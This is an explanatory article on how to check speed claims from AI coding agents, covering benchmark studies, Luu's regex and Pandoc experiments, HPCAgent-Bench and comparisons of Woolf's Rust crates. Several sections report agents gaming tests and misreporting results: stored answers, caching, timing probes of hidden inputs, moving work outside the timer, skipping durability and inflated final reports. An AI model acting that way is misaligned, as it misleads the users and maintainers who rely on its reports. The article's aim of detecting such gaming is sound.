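Open-source maintainers have to decide whether to trust proposed changes, which usually arrive as pull requests. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) compared 1,130 pull requests from agents with 1,130 from people, all intended to improve performance. The pull requests dated from December 2024 to June 2026 and came from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. The researchers took equal numbers from each group every week and excluded human pull requests with visible signs of AI use. Three language models classified the evidence in the pull requests by majority vote.

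| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers accepted the change | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Included evidence of better performance | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| *Main type of evidence, where included:* | | |
| Benchmarks | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Reasoning about the code | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| *Gave a performance figure, where evidence was included* | 50.9% | 52.4% |

Agents offered evidence about as often as people did, but they relied more on arguments, such as that a new method needs fewer steps. Such an argument can be correct without the code running noticeably faster. SkyPilot's agent, for example, made several sensible changes to llama.cpp that had no measurable effect. By the end of the period, agents and people had come to use benchmarks about equally often. In both groups, only about 42% of all pull requests included both evidence and a figure. This number is approximate because the program that searched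 for figures could not read screenshots and was wrong in 11 of the 88 cases the researchers checked.

Peng and colleagues classified evidence about performance, not correctness, and did not run any of the code. A pull request with a careful benchmark would therefore count as validated even if its code gave wrong answers, so maintainers need to ask separately for a comparison of outputs.

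## Checking that the speed is real: overfitting and shortcuts

Code can give correct answers and do well on its benchmarks but still be slow in ordinary use. Dan Luu, an engineer who once worked on Bing's search index, says he now sees a misleading speed claim at least once a week, often about a program rewritten in Rust. In August 2026 he showed how easily an agent can produce such a claim. His experiment is the closest test of Woolf's method, because the agent repeatedly optimized Rust code and had been told not to overfit.

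### A regex engine that was fast on one set of benchmarks

A regex engine searches text for patterns such as `[0-9]{4}`, which matches any four digits in a row. Luu had an agent work in a loop for a month to build a new engine, FRE. The agent measured its progress on rebar, a broad suite of regex benchmarks by the programmer Andrew Gallant. After two weeks, FRE roughly matched the speed of Rust's regex crate, which Luu considers probably the fastest general-purpose engine in the world. After about two more weeks, FRE was 1.4x faster than the crate. Luu deliberately did not supervise the agent beyond telling it not to overfit.

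Luu then tried FRE on a holdout benchmark, a set of ripgrep file searches that the agent had not worked on. On the searches that finished, FRE went from 1.4x faster than the regex crate to about 10x slower, roughly a 14-fold drop in relative speed. On others, its running time grew so fast that he stopped waiting.

Luu then told the agent that he would judge the code on a holdout. After further work, FRE finished every search but was 2.4x slower than the crate overall. However, an agent had written the holdout benchmarks, and Luu thought some of them made little sense. On the ones he considered important, FRE was 4x slower.

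Luu had used the same trick in an earlier experiment, where agents wrote their own versions of the document converter Pandoc. The agents could see one set of tests, and Luu scored them on another. Some agents recognized test inputs and returned stored answers, despite an instruction not to cheat. Several passed every visible test with code that was useless on other documents. When Luu told agents about the hidden tests, their visible scores fell and their hidden scores rose substantially. This may be because agents told "don't overfit" have to judge their own code, whereas agents who know about hidden tests can see that special-casing is a bad way to get a high score.

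The FRE experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from mentioning the holdout, because the agent also had more time. Luu warns that his numbers are more likely to be wrong than usual. He tried to write the post in half an hour, and both times he inspected a benchmark for a minute or so, he found an error. He fixed both errors but expects there are more.

The holdout may also favour the regex crate, since ripgrep uses it and Gallant develops both. Still, only an enormous error could hide the overfitting. The exact figures of 2.4x and 4x are much less certain.

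### Specialization, overfitting and shortcuts

Making a program fast for one particular workload is legitimate. A follow-up post, *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, describes how Luu had an agent tune FRE for the searches that Codex runs on his laptop. The agent optimized the engine on one set of searches, and Luu tested it on later ones. After one round, ripgrep with the tuned engine was 2% faster than standard ripgrep on the later searches. About 94% of the patterns in his search history occurred only once, so the agent could not have done well by memorizing patterns alone. But chance differences in memory layout can change a program's speed by more than 2%, so the gain may not be real.

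In another test, Luu let ripgrep start searching normally while a second thread compiled the pattern to machine code. A few simple, long searches became 2x to 4x faster, but the gain on a representative set of unseen searches was about 7%. Short searches generally become slower because the compiler takes up a thread. Luu accepts this because he cares more about long searches, and about 1 in 100 of his searches takes roughly a minute or more. The program is specialized for the kind of searches he cares about. The gains carry over to new searches of that kind, but he doesn't claim that the program is faster for everyone, and he may lose the gains if his searches change.

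With benchmark overfitting, the gains don't carry over to other inputs of the same kind. This is much older than coding agents. Luu recalls that Sun, a computer maker, found a way to make one program in a standard benchmark suite, SPECfp2000, run 12x faster. The suite has 14 programs and combines their results with a geometric mean, so that one result multiplied the total score by

12^(1/14) ≈ 1.19.

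A buyer could have seen a 19% higher score and gained nothing on other programs. Luu says skilled engineers used to spend a lot of time finding such tricks, but an agent in a loop can now find them by itself.

A shortcut raises the measured speed without doing the intended work any faster. In the SQLite experiment by Vagabond Research, the model cheated on durability, the guarantee that saved data will survive a crash. To provide this, a database normally waits until the disk has stored the data, and skipping that wait can make it seem much faster. The model also benchmarked the wrong programs and silently removed errors from its output.

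A holdout benchmark is good at detecting overfitting but can miss shortcuts, so detecting those requires other checks. For example, a database that never waits for the disk is fast on every workload, including hidden ones.

### Defences against false speedups

*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around several such checks. It has 722 small programs, mostly from scientific computing and machine learning. The researchers used some of them to test three models with downloadable weights: Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi-K2.7 and OSS-120B. A separate program, the judge, checks and times each answer.

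The judge changes the input between timed runs, so an agent's program can't return its previous result. While the agent works, it can get its program's speedup from the judge but can't see the inputs or the program's output. For the final grade, the judge generates new inputs from a different secret seed.

The judge also flags speedups above 2,000x on the main processor or 16,000x on a GPU, which the hardware is unlikely to deliver. It also flags any program that finishes sooner than the machine could read the data at twice its peak memory bandwidth. Another check looks for suspicious source code, such as code that sleeps, reads a timer, opens files or loads other code while running.

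The researchers loosened some of these rules to see whether they were necessary. With fixed inputs, Qwen wrote a program to sum a list of numbers that had a measured speedup of 5,309x. The program stored the total and returned it whenever it received the same list again. On new inputs its speedup was 20x, so caching had inflated the result about 265-fold.

The program cached each list's total and recognized the list by its address in memory and a few sampled numbers. If another part of a larger program changed a number outside the sample, the program could return the old total. This is more dangerous than the accidental caching that Woolf guards against, which only makes the timing wrong. But the program also contained a real 20x speedup, so a user who found the cache should remove it and keep the rest.

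Other attempts were more elaborate. Two programs secretly ran their calculations on the GPU in a test of the CPU. In another test, Qwen tried to find the size of the hidden input. The judge reported only a speedup, so the agent submitted code that slept for a time calculated from the input's size, in order to work out the size from the reported speedup. This didn't help because the final grade used different inputs, and Qwen's final program was no faster than the original.

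The researchers also found a clear case of overfitting. The task was to find the first number above a threshold in a list. The agents could read the script that generated the inputs, and it always placed the only match between 40% and 70% of the way through the list. Twelve of 36 final programs searched that part first. If the match is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, searching from the beginning reads 55% of the list on average, and searching that range first reads 15%. The shortcut could therefore reduce the number of elements read by a factor of 3.7.

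Those 12 programs gave correct answers on every input the script could produce, but they would wrongly return the later match if an earlier number was also above the threshold. The researchers tested 84 programs for this task with a new generator that always included an earlier match, and 33 failed because of that match. In later runs, the agents could not read the new generator, so they had no pattern to exploit. All seven programs from those runs were correct, with speedups of 2.6x to 56x.

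Across the whole project, the judge flagged 54 of 10,633 submissions, or 0.5%, for people to inspect. The true rate of cheating could be higher or lower, because some flagged programs may have been legitimate, and the checks for implausible speed and suspicious code would miss an ordinary-looking program that overfits its inputs. The defences may also have made cheating less worthwhile. Budanaz and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, which may find tricks that the three models tested did not.

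Honest measurements can also produce false speedups if the user keeps the best of many noisy results. Budanaz and colleagues cite a re-examination of four code benchmarks that timed supposedly fast programs over 30 runs and found only about 6% significantly faster than the ordinary versions. For this reason, HPCAgent-Bench counts a speedup only if it passes a statistical test, and otherwise records 1x.

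A real speedup may also be hard to reproduce by running the same agent again. In 20 attempts at one text-search task, Qwen's programs ranged from about half to almost 100 times the original speed.

### A faster training record with disallowed changes

In a 2026 test, a stronger model made real progress and gamed the measurement in the same run. The task was to train a neural network on one GPU, as quickly as possible, to classify the small images in the CIFAR-10 collection with 94% accuracy. Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 five runs each, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Only Fable beat the existing record of 1.98 seconds.

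Fable's main idea was to begin training on smaller images. It started at 24 by 24 pixels, moved to 28 by 28 and finished at the full 32 by 32. The smallest images have 44% fewer pixels than the full ones, so the early steps take much less time. Researchers had already used this technique on larger image collections, but not in the published CIFAR records.

The automatic scorer measured a 22.0% reduction in training time, equivalent to a speedup of 1.28x. An audit then removed the changes that broke the intent of the task, and a 7.6% reduction remained, a speedup of 1.08x. These two figures are not exactly comparable, because the scorer timed each version only 4 to 16 times with a different setup. The researchers later timed Fable's best program 200 times. Their figures show how the disallowed changes added to the real gain:

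| Version | Training time | Reduction from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 1.978 s | |
| Fable, allowed changes only | 1.828 s | 7.6% |
| Also prepares data before the clock starts | 1.766 s | 10.7% |
| Also selects faster machines | 1.726 s | 12.7% |

In these measurements, the disallowed changes account for about 40% of the apparent gain. Fable moved data preparation outside the timed part of the program, though the work still had to be done. It could also resubmit almost identical code until the cloud service assigned it a faster machine. It even made the program pause for 60 seconds before the clock started so that the GPU could cool, which cut the measured time by about 9 milliseconds.

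Fable often turned to these tricks after it had finished what it considered the legitimate work and received an automatic message to keep improving. This is worrying for Woolf's method because he tells the agent to repeat the process until it runs out of ideas. The last few improvements may need more scrutiny than the first.

Fable's reports did not reliably show what had made the program faster. In one run its allowed changes produced practically no speedup, yet its final report listed techniques from the starting program as its own improvements. The report also gave the starting time as about 12 seconds, although the first score in that run was about 2.17. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also gamed the measurement, but less persistently and less cleverly.

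### What this means for Woolf's results

In his successful UMAP prompt, Woolf told the agent to "NEVER hack the benchmarks" and to change only the library code. If the agent obeys, it won't weaken the benchmarks themselves, but it can still overfit to them, because overfitting happens inside the library code. Woolf's eight-step plan also forbids code tailored to the benchmark inputs, but a similar instruction from Luu to the FRE agent did not work.

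None of the UMAP prompts, the eight-step plan or the June prompt includes a holdout benchmark. The agent wrote the UMAP benchmarks, ran them and reported the results. The Python benchmarks in step 7 are the closest to a holdout, because the agent writes them after most of the optimization. They could reveal overfitting if they used different data. But in the June prompt, minimaxir required all Python and Rust benchmarks to become at least 1.2x faster, so by then the Python benchmarks were also optimization targets.

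Woolf does have other safeguards. He uses several input sizes and requires every benchmark to improve, so the agent can't meet the target by overfitting to one size. Comparing the output with a trusted implementation can also catch code that skips necessary work. He was also more involved in his projects than Luu, who left his agent almost alone for a month.

The risk of overfitting also depends on the algorithm. Exact nearest-neighbour search performs the same number of multiplications whatever the vectors contain, so its speed depends almost entirely on how many vectors there are and their dimension. A regex engine's speed depends far more on the content of its input, because one pattern may let it skip most of the text while another requires it to track many possible matches.

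The other three algorithms fall in between. If an agent fills a UMAP or HDBSCAN benchmark with independent random numbers in 768 dimensions, the points will all be nearly the same distance apart. Real embeddings form clusters, so the search for neighbours may take a different number of steps. For gradient-boosted trees, a column of random decimals has hardly any repeated values, but a column in a real table may have only three distinct values and many missing entries. Code that an agent has tuned on random data may therefore be slower or less accurate on real data.

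Nothing in Woolf's account suggests that his crates are as badly overfitted as FRE was. His speedups for exact search will probably carry over to other collections of similar size. Users of the other three algorithms should test the crates on their own data before expecting the same gains.

### A procedure for checking a speedup

A user can carry out most of these steps on a crate like Woolf's without knowing much Rust.

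1. Collect workloads from several sources and divide them by source before the agent starts. For UMAP, the agent could work with embeddings of news articles while the hidden set contains embeddings of photographs. If both sets come from the same articles, the test can't show whether the crate is fast on anything else. The agent still needs benchmarks of its own. In HPCAgent-Bench, agents that received no scores while working wrote programs that ran at about 0.88 times the speed of those by agents that did.

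2. Keep the hidden data, and any script that generates it, somewhere the agent can't read. Tell the agent that a hidden set exists and will decide whether the work succeeded, but don't describe it. Every result the user passes back gives the agent a little information about the hidden set, and choosing between versions by their hidden scores has a similar effect. It is therefore best to save one more set for a single final measurement.

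3. After the agent has finished, generate new inputs with a new random seed and change the input between timed runs. Also try changes that should not affect the speed. For nearest-neighbour search, the user can shuffle the 768 positions in the same way in every vector. This leaves the dot products the same, apart from rounding, so the search should take about as long as before. For a regex engine, the user can replace each ordinary letter with the next one in both the pattern and the text. A large slowdown would suggest that the code relies on an accidental detail of the benchmark.

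4. Time the original and the optimized code on both the visible and the hidden workloads. If the speedup is 3x on the visible set and 2.8x on the hidden one, most of the gain has carried over. If it is only 1.1x on the hidden set, the agent has probably overfitted. The user can then add more varied visible workloads and resume from an earlier version. It helps to print every result, because an average can hide one benchmark that became 12x faster or another that never finishes.

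5. Calculate the hardware limit. For the 307-megabyte table in Woolf's largest benchmark, an M3 Pro needs about 2 milliseconds just to read the data. If an exact search reports 0.5 milliseconds for a single query, it is probably not reading all the data, and the user should find out why. An impressive speedup that breaks no hardware limit may well be genuine. In the SQLite experiment, for example, the mid-level developer reached a speedup of 270x by finding and fixing bugs.

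6. Time the saved versions in order to find the changes that made the most difference, and read those first. Check whether the agent edited the benchmark files. Then look for stored results, pauses, timers, file access and numbers such as 100,000 that match the benchmark sizes. The agent's own summary is not enough. A user who can't read Rust can ask a different model to construct an input on which each change would make the program slower or wrong, and then run the program on that input.

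## Comparing the result with the best existing library

A crate can become 20 times faster than its own first draft and still lose to a library that anyone can install. In February 2026 Woolf compared his crates with existing libraries on his MacBook Pro, using only the CPU. He tested the Rust crates directly against each other, and the Python libraries against the Python versions of his crates:

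| Task | Existing library | Lead of Woolf's crate, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP | fast-umap (Rust) | 2–10x |
| UMAP | umap-learn (Python) | 9–30x |
| HDBSCAN | hdbscan (Rust) | 23–100x |
| HDBSCAN | hdbscan (Python) | 3–10x |
| Boosted trees, training and prediction | treeboost (Rust) | 1.1–1.5x |
| Boosted trees, training | xgboost (Python) | 24–42x |
| Boosted trees, prediction | xgboost (Python) | 1–5x |
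| Exact nearest neighbours, one query | NumPy (Python) | 1–5x |

At that point Woolf was using OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's up to Claude Opus 4.6. The overall range of 2x to 20x he gave in September can't be a simple summary of these comparisons, which run from a tie to 100x.

Woolf reported the February leads without the input sizes, thread counts or library settings used to measure them. Any of these can change a lead severalfold.

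### Strong and weak rivals

A new crate's speedups over existing libraries show roughly how those libraries compare with each other in speed. If the crate is 5x faster than library A and 20x faster than library B on the same data, A is 4x faster than B.

By this calculation, the Python library for HDBSCAN is between 2.3x (23/10) and 33x (100/3) faster than the Rust crate, depending on how the ranges are paired, so the crate is a weak comparison. The Python library also runs compiled code, so being written in Rust doesn't guarantee the crate an advantage. For someone choosing between the implementations, the lead of 3x to 10x over the Python library is the relevant figure, even though the 100x lead over the crate is the largest in the table.

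For boosted trees, the result is the reverse. If Woolf's crate trains 24x to 42x faster than xgboost but only 1.1x to 1.5x faster than treeboost, then treeboost trains roughly 16x to 38x faster than xgboost. Programmers have been optimizing xgboost for over a decade, so a lead that large for a much less popular crate would be surprising in general. More likely, something about these benchmarks put xgboost at a disadvantage, such as small tables or a difference in settings. The calculation is approximate because Woolf may have used different data for the two comparisons, and only one of them included the time spent calling Rust from Python.

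For UMAP, the ranges are too wide to be useful. The fast-umap crate could be slightly slower than umap-learn or 15x faster.

### How treeboost lost its lead

After agents had optimized Woolf's boosted-tree crate, treeboost was still 4x faster. Woolf then told Opus 4.6 to win every benchmark, and it made his crate 1.1x to 1.5x faster than treeboost. If treeboost's original lead was about the same on every benchmark, the crate became roughly 4.4 to 6 times faster than it had been.

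The crate could therefore still be sped up by more than 4x after agents had optimized it. Woolf might not have known this without treeboost. When an agent can't find further improvements, its code may still be much slower than it could be, and comparing it with a good competing library is one of the few ways to find out.

The final lead over treeboost may come from extra effort and not from a better design. Woolf asked the agent to keep going until its code was faster, and he had no reason to give treeboost the same treatment. Perhaps an agent could make treeboost 1.5x faster in an afternoon. Willison saw this effect on a small scale with his number parser. His C version was slower than the Rust one until he asked the model to improve it, and then it was faster.

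A fairer experiment would give an agent the same instructions and the same amount of time on a fork of treeboost. If the fork caught up, people who already use treeboost could get its improvements. The low end of the lead, 1.1x, is also uncertain because where the compiler places code in memory can change the speed by about 10%. An unrelated edit could therefore erase a lead that small.

### How nndex passed NumPy

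Woolf released *nndex*, his nearest-neighbour package, partly because he expected readers to doubt his other results. Its main calculation, the dot product, is so common that library authors have optimized it heavily. nndex only tied with NumPy until Opus added BLAS support and optimized it further, which made it 1x to 5x faster for single queries. Woolf says it was much faster for batches of queries, but gives no figure.

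The BLAS support in *nndex* relied on Accelerate, Apple's library for macOS, and in February NumPy was still faster on Windows and Linux. Woolf predicted that this would change soon, but version 0.2.1 still supports BLAS only on macOS. Its description calls the package faster than NumPy without limiting this to Macs, so anyone planning to run it on a Linux server should test it there first.

NumPy's speed on a Mac also depends on how the user installed it. Since version 2.0, the standard NumPy package for recent versions of macOS uses Accelerate, while other builds often use an open-source library called OpenBLAS. If Woolf's NumPy used OpenBLAS, part of nndex's lead may come from Accelerate being faster than OpenBLAS. A user can check which library NumPy uses with `numpy.show_config()`.

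A 5x lead over NumPy is most plausible for small collections. For 32,254 vectors of 768 numbers, NumPy takes 1.08 milliseconds, and memory bandwidth limits any lead to about 1.6x. But 1,000 vectors of 128 numbers take up only 512 kilobytes, which the processor can read in about 3.4 microseconds even from main memory. At that size, Woolf's NumPy search may spend most of its time on overhead, because it runs about half a dozen NumPy operations, each with around a microsecond of overhead. nndex does the whole search in one call. A 5x lead here saves a few microseconds per query, which matters only to programs that make a great many queries.

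Caching probably does not explain nndex's lead, although nndex stores the results of repeated queries by default. NumPy takes about a millisecond to search the larger collection, and looking up a stored answer should take microseconds, so a benchmark that timed the cache would have shown nndex to be hundreds of times faster.

NumPy is also a general-purpose array library, not a search engine. Faiss, a search library from Meta that includes an exact mode, would be a more demanding comparison. Woolf's February results don't include it, so they show only that nndex is faster than the simplest good solution on a Mac.

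### Which UMAP is the fastest

For UMAP, the best existing library depends on the hardware. In February, Woolf called cuML, NVIDIA's machine-learning library, the only tool that could run UMAP quickly. But cuML needs an NVIDIA GPU, which his MacBook doesn't have, and he found it hard to set up. His results therefore don't include cuML.

*Massive-Scale Out-Of-Core UMAP on the GPU* (Park, Nolet and colleagues, 2026) reports that its version of UMAP ran 22.7x faster on one GPU than a CPU baseline, with speedups of up to 74x using optional support for several GPUs. These figures can't be compared directly with the 9x to 30x lead of Woolf's crate on a laptop CPU, because they come from different machines and data, and a slower baseline makes a speedup look larger.

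The GPU version is also meant for much larger jobs. "Out-of-core" means the program processes data in pieces when it doesn't all fit in the GPU's memory. Park and colleagues were aiming at datasets of tens or hundreds of gigabytes, which can take a CPU hours or days to process. Woolf's largest benchmark table is 0.3 gigabytes. NVIDIA had made a similar change in version 24.10 of cuML, which can build the network of neighbours in batches. Features like these add little or nothing to the speed on a small table, so a comparison there doesn't measure how well they handle the jobs they were made for.

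Mac users have a fast GPU option too. UMAP-MLX runs UMAP through MLX, Apple's library for machine learning on its own chips. *local mlx speedups* (2026), a blog post from three days after Woolf's, reproduces the project's timings, including these:

| Rows | umap-learn | UMAP-MLX | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.87 s | 0.40 s | 12x |
| 2,000 | 6.18 s | 0.36 s | 17x |
| 10,000 | 25.85 s | 0.56 s | 46x |
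| 20,000 | 22.01 s | 0.54 s | 41x |
| 70,000 | 81.40 s | 2.65 s | 31x |

UMAP-MLX compares every pair of points, so it works only for datasets small enough for that to be practical. On those datasets, its speedups over umap-learn overlap with those Woolf reported for his CPU version. Only a test on the same Mac and the same data could show which is faster. Woolf said his GPU results were better than his CPU results, but he wanted to test them further before publishing figures.

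Going from 1,000 to 2,000 rows adds only 1.3 seconds to umap-learn's running time, so about 3.6 of the 4.87 seconds it takes for 1,000 rows probably don't depend on the data. Much of that is likely to be numba compiling umap-learn's functions the first time they run. On a second run in the same program, umap-learn might need only 1.3 seconds for 1,000 rows, which would shrink the 12x speedup to about 3x. Criterion warms up Rust code before timing it, so a fair comparison has to warm up the Python library as well.

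Running umap-learn on 20,000 rows takes 15% less time than running it on 10,000, probably because of a default setting. It makes 500 passes over the map for up to 10,000 points and 200 passes for more, so the number of point updates falls by 20%, from 5 million to 4 million. If a new crate always made 200 passes, it would do only 40% as much of this work as umap-learn on 10,000 rows, and that stage would appear 2.5x faster even if the code were no better.

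Fixing the random seed can distort the comparison even more. People who write benchmarks often fix it to make results repeatable, but in recent versions of umap-learn, a fixed seed restricts the program to one thread. An M3 Pro has 11 or 12 cores, so a crate that used all of them could get much of a 9x lead over single-threaded umap-learn from the thread count alone. Woolf doesn't say whether he fixed the seed.

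Timing only the Rust crate *umap-rs 0.4.5* would leave out the nearest-neighbour search, one of the slowest parts of UMAP. In the example in the crate's documentation, the user has already found the neighbours and passes them in, and the crate then builds the network and arranges the map. If the search takes 6 seconds and everything else takes 4, a complete program that finishes in 8 seconds would appear to be half as fast as umap-rs, when it is actually 1.25x faster than the full 10-second process.

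### Clusters and trees on small tables

The Python hdbscan library speeds up its search for neighbours by dividing the space into regions and skipping those too far away. This works well with a few dimensions. With hundreds of dimensions, it can skip so few regions that it compares almost every pair of points. People often avoid this by running UMAP first and clustering the reduced data, so being faster than hdbscan on tables with 768 columns may matter little to someone who clusters tables with five.

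By default, the library also uses at most four parallel jobs, and only for one step. Part of Woolf's 3x to 10x lead may come from using more cores, which benefits users but isn't a better algorithm. The Tutte Institute, whose researchers include hdbscan's main author, offers a newer package, fast_hdbscan, that uses many cores and is meant for low-dimensional data. Comparing Woolf's crate with that package would better test whether the crate is the fastest, but his February results don't include it.

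xgboost's weakness is probably small tables. To decide where to split a branch, it sorts each column's values into as many as 256 bins, adds up the training errors in each bin, and then checks the boundaries between bins. Adding up the errors takes one step per row and column, while checking takes one step per bin, column and branch. A tree with xgboost's default depth of six can have 32 branches to split at the last level. For a table with 20 columns, the amount of work at that level is roughly:

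| Rows | Adding up errors | Checking bins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 steps | 164,000 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 steps | 164,000 steps |

The number of bins hardly affects the amount of work with a million rows, but with 1,000 rows, most of the work is checking bins. Using 32 bins instead of 256 would then reduce the total from 184,000 steps to about 40,000 (22% as many). The predictions might still be close enough to pass a similarity test, since 1,000 rows contain little detail that fewer bins would lose.

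Using threads also adds fixed overhead. Training 100 trees with six levels each means handing out work to the threads at least 600 times. If each handover takes 50 microseconds, the total is 30 milliseconds. That is trivial in a job that takes a minute but could be most of a 50-millisecond job. Apple's chips can make this worse because they combine fast and slow cores. If a program gives every core an equal share of the work, the fast cores finish early and wait for the slow ones.

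These costs could explain why Woolf's crate was 24x to 42x faster at training but only 1x to 5x faster at prediction, which needs no bins and far less coordination. This explanation is a guess until somebody varies the table size. If the training lead falls steadily as the table grows from 1,000 rows to a million, fixed costs were responsible. If it stays near 30x, the crate contains an improvement that xgboost's developers missed. It would also help to test LightGBM and CatBoost, two other popular boosted-tree libraries that Woolf didn't include.

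### A comparison with matched settings

Before testing three kinds of prompts on a slow Rust rewrite of SQLite, the research blog Vagabond Research measured the rewrite's speed. *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* compared SQLite and the rewrite using one C test program, with the same compiler flags, table layout, queries and method of saving data. Finding a row by its ID in a table of 100 rows took SQLite 0.09 milliseconds and the rewrite 1,815 milliseconds, or about 20,000 times as long.

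The same test gave a plausible result for another database, which makes it less likely that the rewrite's extreme ratio came from a broken test. After readers confused the rewrite with Turso, a separate database that builds on SQLite's original code, the author ran the test on Turso and found it within 1.2x of SQLite. Vagabond Research also published the test program so that others could repeat the comparison.

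The author then used the ratios to look for bugs. Inserting many rows in one batch was 298x slower than in SQLite, and the author took any larger slowdown as a sign of a specific fault. Finding a row was 20,000x slower, which the author traced to a bug in how the rewrite planned its searches.

The same reasoning applies to a program that is suspiciously fast. Woolf's lead over xgboost is about ten times larger for training than for prediction, so it makes sense to look for a mismatch in training. LightGBM could serve as the control in the same benchmark. If it were also 20x faster than xgboost, the benchmark and xgboost's settings would be the first things to check.

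### Can faster code be a copy?

Woolf argues that code faster than anything that exists can't have been copied. This is a good answer to the common criticism that AI-written code just repeats what is on GitHub, if "repeats" means plain copying. A plain copy of xgboost would run at the same speed as xgboost, so his crate is not a plain copy if it is faster under equal conditions.

But the agent could have copied parts from several programs. Suppose program A finds neighbours in 2 seconds and arranges the map in 8, while program B takes 8 seconds to find neighbours and 2 to arrange the map, so both take 10 seconds in total. A program that combines A's neighbour search with B's method of arranging the map would take 4 seconds, 2.5x faster than either, without any new ideas. Copying a program and removing features can have the same effect. For example, a boosted-tree library that can't handle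 missing values could skip a check that xgboost has to make.

The llama.cpp agent in SkyPilot's *research driven agents* similarly wrote new CPU code using an existing technique from the program's GPU versions. Willison's C routine beat Rust's standard parser with a known method, Clinger's fast path.

The agent that had to beat treeboost could probably read its source code, because benchmarking a Rust crate normally involves downloading the source with Rust's build tool. Woolf doesn't say whether the agent read it. Studying a rival's code is normal engineering, and treeboost's licence may well permit reuse, but if the agent did read the code, a faster crate would be weak evidence of an original approach.

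Woolf's argument also depends on whether he compared the crate with every relevant program. A crate that beats fast-umap and umap-learn could still contain ideas, or even code, from a faster program he did not test. A speed test also can't settle a question about copyright, because even the fastest program of its kind could include 200 lines copied from someone else.

The result is useful even if the agent only combined known techniques. Much optimization consists of combining known techniques that nobody had put together before, and it can take an expert weeks. To show that an agent had done more than this, someone would have to switch off its changes one at a time to find the one responsible for the lead, then search earlier papers and programs and find no earlier use of it.

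### Reactions and reruns

The Hacker News thread on Woolf's February post, *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail* (minimaxir, 2026), contains little discussion of the speed figures. Willison called the post his favourite of its kind and wrote that by the end Woolf was rewriting scikit-learn, Python's standard machine-learning library, and making it much faster. Willison's claim about the speed was premature, since the rewrite was unfinished and Woolf gave no figures for it.

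A user called 7777777phil thought the Rust results were good because "someone who knows Rust was steering it", but Woolf says he is not very proficient in Rust. His expertise is in data science, which helped him choose realistic inputs and recognize a bad map or a poor prediction. 7777777phil also credited Woolf's detailed rules file, as did verdverm, who advised against having an agent write such a file. An agent wrote the first version of Woolf's file, and he added to it afterwards.

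The sharpest disagreement was about agents in general, and nobody in it offered a measurement. The user ivraatiems said that Claude's code was usually about as good as their own, and that friends refused to believe it. Another user, rudiksz, rejected this outright, citing their own experience with Claude. Willison replied that anyone who couldn't get useful code from it didn't know how to use it. sarkarsh suggested that both sides were reporting accurately, and that results vary enormously with the files and tools around the model.

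Supporters outside the thread did not check the speeds either. Inspired by Woolf's post, Willison had Claude Code build a word-cloud program in Rust, but he did not compare its speed with anything. The blog post *the skeptic who got benchmaxxed* accepts Woolf's claims about rules files because similar files had helped the blogger's agent move a home server.

Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of the library comparisons. Most of them could not be rerun in February, because Woolf had not released the UMAP, HDBSCAN or boosted-tree code. He thought machine-learning algorithms needed extra care and testing first. He planned to put all three into a larger crate, provisionally named rustlearn, along with simpler methods such as logistic regression and k-means clustering. He said his approach of using two models in turn had also beaten scikit-learn's versions of those simpler methods.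 By then he had released only nndex, his icon renderer, a terminal music editor and the physics simulation.

*nndex* is therefore the easiest result to check, and it is free to use under the MIT licence. However, the space for benchmark results in the documentation for version 0.2.1 contains only a note that images will follow. A rerun needs a few precautions:

- Set `enable_cache=False` and use a different query each time.
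- Set `backend="cpu"` explicitly. A comment in the documentation's example says that nndex selects a GPU automatically if there is one, but the list of settings gives the CPU as the default.
- Give both programs the same four-byte numbers. NumPy often creates eight-byte numbers by default, which would double the data it has to read and could give nndex a false lead of up to 2x.
- Rescale the vectors to length 1 before timing either program, since nndex does this only once, when it loads the data.
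- Compare batches with batches. NumPy can also search for many queries in one matrix multiplication, and a loop of single NumPy queries would make nndex's batch mode look better than it is.

Running the test with 1,000, 30,000 and 1 million vectors, on both a Mac and a Linux machine, would show where the lead of up to 5x occurs and whether NumPy is still faster without Apple's library.

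## Deciding whether to try it and whether to use the result

### How much faster other code might become

The possible speedup depends heavily on how much waste the program contains. Two benchmarks are close to opposite extremes. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents deliberately slow programs, and the agents made them 3x to 10x faster on average. *FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents established Python projects, and the average speedup was at most 1.1x.

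To make their 12 tasks, Cui and colleagues adapted open-source C code and inserted bottlenecks, such as loops that don't use SIMD and data scattered around memory. A separate solver wrote a faster version of each program, so the researchers knew that a solution existed. They also made easy tasks harder until a trial agent passed only about 45% of the candidates. The final programs have a median length of about 15,000 lines. They tested five models in three kinds of agent software, in seven combinations:

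| Model | Agent software | Geometric mean speedup | Tasks with a valid result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | OpenCode | 9.9x | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCode | 9.2x | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 8.2x | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenCode | 7.4x | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 6.7x | 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | OpenCode | 5.7x | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | OpenCode | 3.1x | 12 |

GLM-5.1 ranks first only because it has no valid result on the two tasks with the smallest gains, where no agent achieved more than a 2.3x speedup. On the nine tasks that both models completed in OpenCode, GPT-5.5 averaged 13.7x and GLM-5.1 averaged 9.8x. Each combination of model and coding tool ran only once per task, so a single result can also change the order. Opus 4.7 made a text-processing program 23x faster in OpenCode but only 1.04x faster in Claude Code. Without that task, Claude Code would have the higher average,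 7.9x to OpenCode's 6.7x.

Differences between tasks are more useful for predicting a gain. On 10 of the 12 tasks, at least one agent reached a speedup of more than 10x. On the other two, the best results were 1.28x and 2.29x, even though the researchers had deliberately slowed those programs down.

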